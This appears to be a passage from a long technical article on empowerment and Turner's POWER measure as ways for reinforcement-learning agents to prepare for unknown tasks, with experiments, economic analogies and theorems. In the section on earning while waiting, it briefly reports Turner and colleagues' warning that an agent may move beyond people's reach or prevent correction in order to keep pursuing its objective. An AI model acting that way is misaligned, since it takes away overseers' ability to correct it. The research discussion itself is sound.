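A lower bound can still rank states wrongly. If the agent has practised its skills in a meadow and never at the peak, the meadow may have the higher estimate. Practising everywhere is impossible in a large world, so SEE trains the skills where the potential policy goes. In each episode, the potential policy acts for the first 100 steps, and then the agent follows a randomly chosen skill for the remaining steps (300 in the robot simulations and up to 900 in Craftax-Classic). The skills learn to work from the places the potential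 policy reaches, and the potential policy learns from their values which of those places are best. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes from the same start, the potential policy no longer reliably found good positions.

They also prove that, with a perfect classifier and exact updates, effective empowerment from a fixed starting state never falls from one round to the next. Neural networks do not meet these conditions. In addition, the subtraction that turns scores into probabilities discourages exploration, so SEE leaves it out for the first 30 per cent of training and phases it in over the next 50 per cent. Until it is fully phased in, the potential policy is trained on an objective that is not a lower bound on empowerment.

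### An ant, a ball and three blocks

Three of the tests were robot simulations. Two used a four-legged "ant" in a walled arena with a ball, and the third, BuilderBench, used a gripper with three blocks in the corner of a play area. For each test, Ji and colleagues decided which variables the classifier could use, and so which changes counted as outcomes. The policies always received the full state.

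| Test | What counts as an outcome | Potential policy | Skills | Older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 variables, including joints and ball | Walks to the centre and stays | Spread out across the arena | Barely move |
| AntSoccer | Position of the ball | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions | Do not reliably reach the ball |
| BuilderBench | Positions of the blocks | Moves behind the blocks and stays | Knock the blocks in different directions | Disturb the blocks but do not stay near them |

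The two older methods were Mohamed and Rezende's and LatentGCE, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2021. LatentGCE learns a simplified description of the world in which outcomes change in proportion to actions, so a formula gives the capacity. Both methods measure open-loop empowerment, which is poorly suited to a body that must keep its balance. The results come from five training runs with different random seeds for SEE and LatentGCE, and three for Mohamed and Rezende's method. Each trained agent was tested in 128 new worlds.

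Ji and colleagues tested their method, LatentGCE, on two simple problems, balancing a pendulum and moving a ball in a box. It found the states with the highest empowerment, while their version of Mohamed and Rezende's method did not. Neither of the two older methods in the comparison had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues had to write their own versions, which may have performed worse than the originals.

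*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence about the inner problem by estimating empowerment from recordings of past behaviour, without letting the agent try anything new. In the soccer arena, the estimate rose as the ant approached the ball, fell sharply when it kicked the ball away, and rose again as it caught up. In a maze it was highest at the junctions, and it collapsed at the entrances to teleporters with random exits. The estimate for a gripper fell while it held a block in the air, because opening the gripper would have meant losing the block.

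Kicking the ball lowers the agent's estimated empowerment, so an agent rewarded for its empowerment at every step may just stand next to the ball. SEE deals with this by handing control to a skill. Garg and colleagues, whose agents had goals to reach, instead gave a bonus for the highest empowerment reached anywhere in an episode, so an agent lost none of the bonus by leaving a good state. This sped up learning on five of their combinations of task and recorded data, and on the rest the agent did about as well as without the bonus.

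### Tools, shelter and enemies

Craftax-Classic is a survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player has 17 actions and sees only part of the world. SEE receives this view as 1,345 numbers. The game tracks 22 achievements, including collecting wood, placing a table, making a stone pickaxe, eating a cow and defeating a zombie. *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) lists four that a standard learning agent could not achieve: collecting a diamond, defeating a zombie, making an iron pickaxe and making an iron sword.

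After a billion steps without any reward from the game, SEE unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method based on intrinsic motivation. That method, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), rewards an agent for reaching states whose futures are hard to predict. It had outperformed several well-known curiosity methods.

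The lead is substantial, but seeking empowerment may not account for all of it. For every counted step, SEE ran another 0.9 steps in the simulator to train its classifier, so its billion steps were really about 1.9 billion. The subtraction that makes the values a lower bound was also at only 40 per cent of its full strength at that point. In a separate test, Ji and colleagues found that the agent unlocked more than nine achievements when they left the subtraction out throughout, and far fewer when they included it from the start. So the version that did best on the game's own list of achievements was one whose values no longer estimated empowerment.

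The potential policy gathered wood and saplings. In one episode it also built a crafting table and made a wooden sword before the switch. From that point, different skills made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace, slept or defeated an enemy. Early in training, one agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues describe as a house built for protection from the enemies that appear at night. Agents also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons.

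The achievement counts and the rise in estimated empowerment are averages over five seeds, each tested in 128 random worlds. Achievements include making tools and defeating enemies, so the averages are partial evidence for toolmaking and fighting. The illustrations of toolmaking, the house and the fights with enemies each come from a single seed. Selected episodes from the other four seeds also show agents placing objects around themselves, so building was not limited to one run. Because these episodes were selected, they don't show how often agents built.

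It is also unclear whether the agent built the house for protection. Placing a plant or a table uses up saplings or wood, which changes the inventory, and SEE counted inventory changes as outcomes. An agent might therefore surround itself with objects even if there were no enemies. Removing the enemies, or checking whether agents with a house live longer, would help separate the two explanations.

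Agents that pursue empowerment had reshaped their surroundings before, in much simpler worlds. Salge and colleagues found in 2014 that simulated flying agents removed the blocks along the centre of their world but often left those in the corners, where the gain was too small to be worth leaving the middle. The rearranged worlds suited the kind of agent that had made them and usually gave less empowerment to agents with different bodies.

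A dead agent has no control over anything, so it loses all the empowerment it could have collected later, and neither policy needs a separate reward for staying alive. However, any objective that gives a positive reward at every step also encourages survival. Ji and colleagues trained another agent with a reward of 1 for each step it survived, and it learned to stay alive but not to craft anything complex. Survival combined with gathering and toolmaking is therefore better evidence for a distinctive effect of empowerment than survival alone.

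### Which variables count

In Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the inventory, which they represented with 12 numbers. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent would gain empowerment by controlling these precisely, including by learning to lower its own health. This reason is sensible, but it relies on knowing that health should be protected and wood collected.

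The choice also makes the achievement count less independent of the training objective. Of the 22 achievements, 12 are for collecting or making an inventory item, and four are for placing something made from the inventory. An agent that learns to change its inventory in many ways will unlock some of these almost by definition. The other six (eating cows, eating plants, drinking, waking up and defeating two kinds of enemy) are better evidence that control over the inventory leads to other abilities.

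Counting every variable also affects the result. The ant has 42 variables, and it can change many of them by moving a leg slightly. When all of them were counted, the classifier in one variant of SEE learned to recognise tiny movements, so the measured information was high while the potential policy hardly moved. This variant was in one respect more faithful to the definition than the standard one, because its classifier measured information from the particular state where the skill began. The standard version for the robot simulations trains the classifier on pairs of states from anywhere along a journey, which makes it harder to fit such small details. In Craftax-Classic, however, the more faithful version worked best, and with the other version the estimated empowerment collapsed even though the achievement count stayed high.

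In a continuous world without noise, even the slightest difference is a separate outcome. Garg and colleagues show that K skills therefore reach a mutual information of γ log K as long as their paths never share a state. With 50 skills and γ = 0.99, this comes to about 5.6 bits, whether the skills lead to 50 different parts of the arena or to 50 slightly different positions of one leg. Like Jung and colleagues, they add noise, in this case to the agent's actions. SEE adds noise to the states that its robot classifiers receive, and limits what they can recognise by scoring only movement across the learned map. When Ji and colleagues replaced this score with a more flexible one, estimated empowerment in Ant rose but the behaviour got worse. A rising estimate is therefore not enough to show that an agent is gaining useful control.

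Mohamed and Rezende thought that learning from images would avoid this kind of choice, because the agent would take account of every object it could see. But using a camera still favours some outcomes over others, since it records a flickering light but not what is inside a closed box. The two tests in the soccer arena show how much depends on the designer's judgement of what matters. With the same body and the same kind of arena, the ant walked to the centre when every variable counted and to the ball when only the ball did.

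## The best achievable reward averaged over tasks

Counting only the ball as an outcome amounts to a guess that the ant's later tasks will involve the ball. A designer can instead state the guess directly as a distribution over tasks, and score each state by the average, over those tasks, of the best reward the agent could achieve from there once the task is announced.

For a task with reward function R, the optimal value V*(s, R) is the highest expected return that any policy can earn from state s. The agent does not know R yet, so it averages over the task distribution:

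average optimal value of s = Σ p(R) V*(s, R), summed over the possible tasks.

The agent learns its task before choosing a policy, so the average is over the highest reward it can achieve on each task. An agent that had to commit to one policy before learning its task would usually earn less.

### A and C change places

Suppose a fair draw picks one of the four colours, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for making that colour. The agent chooses its position before the draw and presses a button after it.

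| Position | Empowerment | Average reward, pressing after the draw | Average reward, pressing before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 bits | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.64 bits | 0.7 | 0.25 |

At A the agent succeeds whenever the draw picks red or blue, which is half the time. At B it always succeeds. At C it can try for any colour and succeeds seven times in ten. If it had to press before the draw, all three positions would be equally good, so they differ only because the agent can respond to the task.

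B is best on both measures, but empowerment ranks A above C and average optimal value ranks C above A. The rankings differ because errors and missing colours affect the two measures differently. Capacity depends on how well the colour reveals which button the agent pressed. C's errors obscure this enough to remove 1.36 of the 2 bits, or about two thirds, yet they reduce the reward by only 30 per cent. The colours that A cannot make halve its reward and have no effect on its capacity. In a world with 100 equally likely colours, A would still have 1 bit of empowerment, but its average reward would be 0.02.

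If C's buttons worked with a different probability q, the average reward there would be q. C would overtake A on average reward at q = 0.5, but would not match A's capacity until q reached about 0.81. Between these values, the two measures rank A and C in opposite orders.

Noise causes the reversal here. Without it, an agent that can reach k of N equally likely goals has an average reward of k/N and an empowerment of log₂ k, and both rise with k. Ranking states by empowerment in such a world is therefore the same as assuming that every outcome the sensors can distinguish is equally likely to be the goal. The logarithm still matters if the agent has to gamble. Suppose there are 16 possible goals. One door leads to a room where the agent can reach four of them, and another leads with equal probability to a room where it can reach one or a room where it can reach all 16. Average empowerment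 is 2 bits behind either door, but average reward is 0.25 behind the first and 0.53 behind the second.

Ji and colleagues give an example much like A and C. From one starting state, an agent can reliably reach either of two end states. From another, it can aim for any of three but often lands in a different one. When the reward of every state comes from the same distribution, the second start gives the better average return despite its lower empowerment.

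A simulation by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues gives some idea of how common such disagreements are. They generated 50,000 one-step situations, in groups of 50, each with eight actions, five outcomes and random probabilities linking actions to outcomes. One of their scores ranks situations exactly as average reward does when each outcome is equally likely to be the goal. Its rank correlation with empowerment was 0.58, which means the two measures agreed on the order of about 79 per cent of pairs within a group. Every outcome in these situations was a possible goal, and agreement could be much worse if many of the outcomes an agent controls were useless.

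### From average optimal value to POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) used this average to define an agent's power. It started from a common view in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and treated the optimal value under R as the ability to achieve the goal R.

The plain average has two defects for this purpose. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer influence. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent adds up more and more rewards. A dead end that pays 0.5 per step is worth 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, although the agent has no more control in the second case. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the present reward and rescale the rest:

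POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V*(s, R) − R(s)] over the task distribution.

After the subtraction, the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights sum to 1, so POWER is an average reward per step, starting with the next step. If the colour the agent makes stays in place and gives reward at every step, the POWER of A, B and C is 0.5, 1 and 0.7 at any discount factor. The rescaling never changes the order of states, but the subtraction can if some states give more reward on average than others.

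Turner and colleagues often use a broader task distribution, in which every state gets its own random reward between 0 and 1. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). An agent stuck in a dead end therefore has a POWER of 1/2, and an agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has 2/3. If it can visit the other state but must return on the following step, its POWER is

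(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. The agent has a choice only on every other step, so its POWER lies between the other two values.

With the same kind of random reward on each colour, the average reward is 2/3 at A and 4/5 at B. At C, the agent presses the button for the best colour and gets 0.7 × 0.8 from successes plus 0.1 × 1.2 from the other three colours, a total of 0.68. C is still slightly ahead of A. A miss at C now usually earns some reward, and one of the two colours available at A is usually fairly good. The size of C's advantage therefore depends heavily on the task distribution.

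POWER also assumes that the agent will find the best policy for any task. In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) points out that some policy has the reader buy a winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. In one of Turner's examples, the left branch of a path leads to two end states and the right branch leads to three, but two of the three can each be reached only by taking one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With random rewards and no discounting, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that has not found the two rare actions can reach only one end state on the right, so for that agent the right branch is worth 1/2. Turner proposes replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Potential empowerment has the same weakness as POWER, since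 it would also count all three end states on the right.

### Earning while waiting

An agent that is waiting for a task may also be able to earn something in the meantime. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied an agent whose designer knows the true reward function and reveals it at a random time t. Let R̄(s) be the average reward of state s over the task distribution. If the agent follows an optimal policy from time t onwards, its expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the expected value of

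(1 − γ) Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ, γ), with the sum running from i = 0 to t.

The sum covers the reward the agent earns up to the announcement, and the last term covers how well placed it is when the announcement comes. Turner and colleagues compare the agent to an Uber driver between customers, who benefits from waiting where many likely trips begin, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders. If every state has the same average reward, only POWER at the announcement matters. If the announcement never comes, the best the agent can do is maximise R̄.

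The problem becomes simpler when the announcement has the same probability p at every step. The agent can then treat

(1 − p)R̄(s) + p × (average optimal value of s)

as an ordinary reward, with (1 − p)γ as its discount factor. This resembles the outer problem of an agent that maximises its empowerment, with average optimal value in place of E(s). The difference is that Turner and colleagues derived their formula from the aim of earning as much reward as possible on the eventual task, whereas the use of empowerment as a reward rests on a hypothesis that control will help.

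Their result assumes that the agent's behaviour doesn't affect when the announcement comes. A driver who waits somewhere with no phone signal breaks this assumption. Turner and colleagues themselves warn that an agent may wander too far for people to correct it, or may prevent correction so that it can keep pursuing its present objective.

### Kreps and the value of a larger menu

Economists studied the same average four decades before POWER. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered a person who first chooses a set of options, called a menu, and later picks one item from it.

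One restaurant serves only fish, another only steak, and a third both. Someone booking a table for next week who is sure they will want fish has no reason to prefer the third restaurant to the first. A person who is certain of their tastes values a menu by its best item, so they value two menus combined no more than the better of the two. Kreps studied people who may strictly prefer the combined menu to either part. They also never consider a menu worse than a smaller one it contains, and this property is the "preference for flexibility" in the title of Kreps's paper.

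Kreps proved that, given a further consistency condition, such a person chooses as if uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu M has the form

U(M) = Σ max u(x, θ), with the maximum over items x in M and the sum over possible future tastes θ.

Here u(x, θ) combines how much the person would enjoy x with taste θ and how likely that taste is. If the person is equally likely to prefer fish or steak, and getting the preferred dish is worth 1, the two specialised restaurants are worth 0.5 each and the third is worth 1. These are also the values of positions A and B. The larger menu is worth more because the person will know their taste by the time they order, just as the agent knows its task when it presses a button.

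Turner and colleagues calculate POWER by starting from a task distribution and working out which states are valuable. Kreps's theorem works in the opposite direction, from a person's choices among menus to a set of tastes that would explain them. The choices do not fully determine the answer, because a taste with a probability of 0.2 and an enjoyment of 5 adds as much to a menu's value as one with a probability of 0.5 and an enjoyment of 2. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) recovered a unique set of possible tastes by letting menus contain lotteries as well as guaranteed items. Position C is a menu of this kind, with four lotteries over colours.

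Dekel and colleagues also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, such as a dieter who would rather the restaurant had no cake. Average optimal value cannot represent this preference. An extra option never reduces the value, because an optimal agent can ignore options it does not need.

Nehring (1999) extended the analysis to plans in which the menu depends on chance. For example, a path may or may not be open when the agent arrives. Economists call the value of the best item on a menu its indirect utility, so Nehring's "expected indirect utility" is the economic counterpart of average optimal value.

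This work is also relevant to an agent that cannot list its future tasks. Dekel and colleagues note that Kreps later reinterpreted the 1979 model as one of unforeseen contingencies. People can prefer to keep their options open without being able to say what might happen, and if their choices are consistent enough, they will still look as though they had a list of possibilities in mind.

### Turner's objections to empowerment

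An appendix to Turner's thesis compares POWER directly with empowerment. The main objection is that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon n and doesn't account for the agent's discount factor. A figure shows three small worlds without noise in which the standard definition of empowerment gives strange results.

In one of them, empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never settles on a value as the horizon grows. Even a row of three cells has this effect if the agent starts in the middle and has to move at every step. After an odd number of steps it can be at either end, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but after an even number it is always back in the middle, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

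Empowerment is the same in the other two worlds, although it should differ. In a simple version, the agent travels through one of two towns and then on to one of two ports. In the restricted world, each town has a road to only one port, and the two roads lead to different ports. In the free world, each town has roads to both ports. In both worlds, the agent can reach two places after one step and two after two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons. But an agent that wants to visit the left town and the right port can do both only in the free world. If each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best total reward averages about 1.23 in the restricted world and 1.33 in the free one.

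Later versions of empowerment answer some of these objections. Ji and colleagues use a random horizon set by the discount factor γ, and POWER also needs a discount factor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the whole trajectory as the outcome, and without noise their measure is the logarithm of the number of trajectories the agent can tell apart. Turner concedes in an appendix that a capacity based on trajectories might handle the odd cases, but still prefers POWER for reinforcement learning because it is defined using optimal value. The table applies each measure to the two examples above and to A and C.

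| Measure | Three cells, starting in the middle | Towns and ports | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, fixed horizon and final state | Alternates between 1 and 0 bits | Tie | A |
| Empowerment, random horizon | Approaches 0.5 bits as γ approaches 1 | Tie | A |
| Empowerment, whole trajectory | Gains 1 bit every two steps | 1 bit restricted, 2 bits free | A |
| POWER, random reward for each state | Approaches 0.58 as γ approaches 1 | Free world higher | C |

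A random horizon removes the alternation but leaves the tie, because the outcome is still a single place. Using whole trajectories as outcomes breaks the tie, since the free world has four routes and the restricted one has two. But the total then keeps growing with the horizon, so someone still has to fix a horizon or divide by its length.

No version of empowerment in the table changes the ranking of A and C. The choice between them involves one press and one colour, so there are no earlier states to include and nothing to react to along the way.

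*Variational Intrinsic Control* reports that in a dangerous grid world, measuring empowerment with fixed plans severely underestimated it and led agents towards places where they had little control. Agents preferred the centre of the grid when their skills could react to what happened. Average optimal value avoids this error because an optimal policy already responds to each new state.

### What the task distribution costs

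Average optimal value determines where an agent should wait only if someone can supply the task distribution. POWER can rank states in almost any order if that distribution is extreme enough. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible task is to be in a certain dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER, because the agent is certain to get its reward there even though it has no control. They therefore ask which rankings hold for most distributions, an approach that also underlies their theorems on which actions most reward functions favour.

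Even a uniform distribution depends on how someone lists the tasks. Suppose the list has eight jobs that need red and one for each of the other colours. If all 11 jobs are equally likely, A's average reward is 9/11, or 0.82, and C's is still 0.7, so the ranking reverses again. Empowerment similarly depends on the choice of sensors, but choosing sensors takes less knowledge than assigning rewards and probabilities to tasks.

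Average optimal value also takes more computation in one respect, since every task needs its own optimal policy. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tested their ideas in small grid worlds because a program could calculate the optimal values there. The game SafeLife was far too big for this method.

The distribution also determines which options the agent will protect. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), Alice asks for avocado toast but has almost always chosen cake. A robot that trusts Alice's past choices completely has little reason to keep the avocados. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to give both possibilities substantial weight until it learns more. They also point out that the more the robot trusts its evidence about what people want, the more useful work it can do now, but the less protection it has if the evidence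 is misleading.

The choice between A and C shows how much reward such a mistake can lose. When one colour gives a reward of 1, the average reward from waiting at A equals the combined probability of red and blue, while waiting at C gives 0.7 whatever the task. If the agent believes the combined probability is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, it will wait at A and get 0.5 on average instead of 0.7. If it believes the probability is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, it will wait at C and get 0.7 instead of an average of 0.9. An agent guided by empowerment waits at A in both cases without estimating any probabilities, so it loses 0.2 in the first case and nothing in the second.

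## What is proved about empowerment and unknown rewards

Waiting at A without estimating any probabilities works well when the tasks happen to suit A, but this one example does not show that empowerment is useful in general. Salge and colleagues stated the general claim in their 2013 survey and named it the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, empowerment gives an artificial agent a motive that does not depend on any task, and the resulting behaviour is "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". They counted balancing a pole and finding the centre of a maze among its successes so far. But the hypothesis does not specify the range of goals or the size of the benefit, so nobody could prove or refute it as stated.

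In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues replaced it with a precise statement about random rewards, which they proved for finite worlds. They also found counterexamples to several natural extensions.

### Central states

Some early support for the hypothesis came from mazes and networks. A state has high closeness centrality if the shortest paths from it to all other states are short on average, so an agent that waits there can reach a randomly placed goal quickly. Salge and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv found that empowerment and closeness centrality were correlated, both in a grid with a pushable box and in random networks. The correlation would be useful because an agent can compute its n-step empowerment from its immediate surroundings, whereas centrality depends on the whole world. It fails when something important, such as a box, is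 more than n steps away. Salge and colleagues wrote that nobody had even a partial account of when the correlation holds.

Path lengths are also a poor description of a noisy world, where an agent may not arrive where it was heading. Ji and colleagues instead describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less:

p(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in s after t steps), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

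These shares add up to 1 and form the policy's occupancy. For any reward that depends only on the state, the average reward per step is Σ p(s) r(s), so the occupancy is enough to score the policy.

The reachable set of a starting state s₀ consists of the occupancies of all policies from that state. If two occupancies are in the set, so is every mixture of them, since the agent can choose randomly between the two policies at the start. In a finite world the set is therefore a solid with flat faces and corners. For any reward function, one of the corners is at least as good as every other point, because the average reward is a weighted sum of the shares.

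If only the final colour counts, the reachable set at position B is a pyramid with four corners, one for each colour. At A it is the edge that joins red to blue. At C it is a smaller pyramid inside the first, because no button at C can make any colour certain.

### Empowerment as a radius

To measure the size of such a set, Ji and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one distribution, p, from another, q:

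D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s)/q(s)].

D(p‖q) is large when p gives high probability to outcomes that are rare under q. If p always gives red and q gives each of the four colours equally often, D(p‖q) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Swapping p and q changes the value, so D is not an ordinary distance. In this example D(q‖p) is infinite, because q gives some probability to colours that are impossible under p.

Their Theorem 4.1, which extends a result by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, identifies potential empowerment with the radius of the reachable set:

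potential empowerment of s₀ = minimum over q of [maximum over reachable p of D(p‖q)].

The minimum is reached at the distribution q whose divergence from the farthest reachable occupancy is smallest. This q is the centre of the set of reachable occupancies, and that smallest divergence is the radius. At B, the centre is an even mixture of the four colours, and every corner is 2 bits away. At A, the centre is half red and half blue, and each end of the edge is 1 bit away. At C, the set is a smaller pyramid with a radius of 0.64 bits.

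The centre need not be halfway between the corners. On the blocked route, an agent with a fixed plan can either stay outside for certain or try to get through and succeed half the time. The centre of this set gets through 20 per cent of the time, and both corners are 0.32 bits from it, which is the open-loop empowerment of the route. The agent reaches the centre by trying to get through 40 per cent of the time, the same choice that gave the maximum before. In general, the best skills lie at corners at the full radius from the centre, and the centre is their weighted average.

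Ji and colleagues describe highly empowered states as central, but the centre in the theorem is a distribution over future states. A highly empowered state is central only in the sense that very different futures can be reached from it. The theorem does give a rule for comparing two states: if everything reachable from the first is also reachable from the second, the second has at least as much empowerment and offers at least as much reward on every task. This rule applies when comparing B with either A or C. It doesn't apply to A and C, because neither one's reachable set contains the other's. The radius still ranks A and C, but that ranking guarantees nothing about reward.

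A second result explains why doors and junctions tend to score highly. Suppose the hiker at the peak wants to reach one particular valley and picks one of the eight trails at random on each attempt. The hiker needs eight attempts on average, but only one if they commit to the right trail. The logarithms of these numbers differ by log₂ 8 − log₂ 1 = 3 bits, which is the hiker's empowerment at the peak. Ji and colleagues prove that in any finite world, potential empowerment equals the largest average amount by which committing to a skill can reduce the logarithm of the expected number of attempts.

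### A key at the end of a corridor

A five-by-five grid world shows the difference between physical and information-theoretic centrality. The agent starts at the bottom of a corridor, and a key is at the top. The agent can move in four directions, stay still, and pick up or drop the key at the key's cell. It can enter the regions on either side of the corridor only when it has the key.

Ji and colleagues trained a policy on potential empowerment with γ = 0.99. The agent passed through the middle of the grid to the top, picked up the key, and returned to the middle, where it stayed. An agent in the middle can reach the side regions quickly only if it has the key. Skills that started from the middle with the key spread through the whole grid.

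The reachable set has far too many corners to list, so the calculation sampled them. For each starting state, it drew 1,000 random reward functions and found the best occupancy for each, which is always a corner. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm then computed how often to use each corner. This gives a lower bound on empowerment that improves as the sample grows. The experiment shows the agent fetching a tool without being rewarded for it, in a world where the tool has one obvious use and the agent can find out exactly what the tool does.

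### A guaranteed gain on random rewards

To connect empowerment with tasks, Ji and colleagues suppose that the agent has a set of skills and then learns a reward function, which gives every state a random number. The numbers are independent of one another and come from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero. The agent picks the skill that does best under this reward. Its expected result, averaged over reward functions, is

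J(s₀) = average over r of [maximum over skills z of Σ p(s|s₀,z) r(s)].

An agent that chose its skill before learning the reward would get zero on average, so J is entirely the benefit of being able to respond. Theorem 4.3 sets a minimum for it:

J(s₀) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8.

The information is in nats and the denominator is about 2.02, so each bit guarantees a gain of at least 0.34. The theorem holds for any set of skills in any finite world. For the best possible set, the information on the right-hand side equals the potential empowerment of s₀.

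J is closely related to average optimal value. J uses a Gaussian task distribution, measures reward per step, and limits the agent to the skills it already has. An agent that could use any policy would do at least as well, so the lower bound on J also applies to average optimal value when it uses the same task distribution and reward per step. Myers and colleagues prove a related bound on a person's reward when a machine is helping them.

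The theorem fixes the variance of the rewards, so the units need some care. For a chosen reference distribution b over the states, it gives the reward of state s a variance of 1/b(s). With N states and a uniform b, each reward has a variance of N. Ji and colleagues chose this scale so that describing the world in finer detail does not change the tasks. For example, if a designer splits each of two states into two halves, and every skill divides its time evenly between the halves, the variance of each reward rises from 2 to 4 but the spread of possible returns stays the same.

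In practice, a task's rewards do not get larger when the world has more states. Dividing both sides by √N expresses the gain in standard deviations of a single state's reward. The table gives the gain in these units for an agent that can reliably reach any of N destinations, ignoring the time it spends at the start.

| Destinations | Empowerment | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
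| 2 | 1 bit | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.34 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 0.36 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 0.23 | 2.51 |

The actual gain keeps rising as destinations are added, but the guaranteed gain rises and then falls. With 10,000 destinations, an agent with the highest possible empowerment would be guaranteed a gain of less than 0.05 standard deviations but would actually gain nearly 3.9. The theorem therefore proves that empowerment has some value for tasks of this kind, but in a large world it gives very little information about how much.

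### Why more information means more reward

The proof has two steps. The first compares one skill, z, with a random choice among all the skills. The best skill for a given reward does at least as well as the better of these two. The larger of any two numbers x and y is

½(x + y) + ½|x − y|.

Averaged over reward functions, x and y are both zero, so only the second part remains. The difference x − y has a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation d(z) depends on how far the occupancy of z is from the average occupancy of the skills:

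d(z)² = Σ [p(s|z) − p(s)]² / b(s).

The average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Halving this gives J ≥ d(z)/√(2π) for every skill z.

In the second step, Ji and colleagues prove that skills cannot carry much information unless their occupancies differ. They use standard inequalities between measures of divergence to show that the mutual information is at most c times the root mean square of d(z). The theorem follows from the two steps because skills that carry much information must spend their time in different states, and such skills usually earn different amounts when every state has its own independent reward.

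Each step loosens the bound. The first ignores every skill except one, so the bound becomes looser as the number of useful skills grows. The second loosens it most when the agent's actions only slightly shift the probabilities of the outcomes, because halving the shift then halves the gain but cuts the information to about a quarter. Two small tests confirm this pattern. In a world with four end states, the bound became tighter as the actions became more reliable. In a world where every action was fully reliable, it became looser as the number of end states increased.

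### Two reliable destinations or three unreliable ones

A guaranteed minimum cannot show which of two states is better. Ji and colleagues compare a start that leads to two reliable end states with one that leads to three unreliable ones. From the second start, the agent reaches its target with probability 23/30, about 77 per cent, and lands in each of the other two end states about 12 per cent of the time. Empowerment is 1 bit at the first start and 0.57 bits at the second, but the expected gain J is 0.80 at the first and 0.95 at the second. The less empowered start is therefore better, as C was compared with A.

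This comparison depends on the scale of the rewards, which have a variance of 2 with two end states and 3 with three. If both starts were in the same world and all rewards had the same variance, the gains would be 0.56 and 0.55 standard deviations, so the more empowered start would be very slightly better. On this common scale, the less empowered start is better only if the agent hits its target from there more than seven times in nine. At 80 per cent, the gains are 0.56 and 0.59, although empowerment is still much higher at the first start, at 1 bit against 0.66.

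An agent that moves to a more empowered state raises its guaranteed gain, but may lower its actual gain. If preparedness means doing well on average once the task arrives, the theorem supports having some empowerment over having none, but it supports moving to the most empowered state only if the agent can still reach everything from there that it could reach before.

### Many bits in a very small space

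In a continuous world, empowerment can grow without limit while its value for ordinary tasks shrinks to zero. Ji and colleagues construct a world with K skills, each of which takes the agent straight to its own end point. These skills carry the same γ log K of information that Garg and colleagues calculated, however close together the end points are. If all the end points lie within a distance ε of one spot, and the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, then the average rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε.

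An agent with γ = 0.99 and a thousand end points inside a ball one millimetre in radius has 9.9 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the best skill yields less than 0.002 more reward than the worst. A million end points in the same ball would double the empowerment without changing this limit. With a continuous range of end points, the empowerment is infinite.

This does not contradict the theorem for finite worlds, because neighbouring states in that theorem have unrelated rewards. As the grid gets finer, the reward functions become more jagged, and an agent can benefit from being able to choose between two adjacent points. Few practical tasks are like this. For example, a robot putting a cup on a table does not usually get a large reward at one point and a large penalty a micrometre away.

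The ant that learned tiny leg movements had the same problem, which *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes as a general limitation of training skills on mutual information. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) describes one remedy, METRA, which replaces mutual information with a measure that accounts for the distance between outcomes. Skills then score well for ending far apart, not just in recognisably different places. This suits an agent preparing for smooth tasks better, but someone has to decide how to measure distance, because a robot arm's joint angles can change a lot while its hand barely moves.

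### Control over the wrong things

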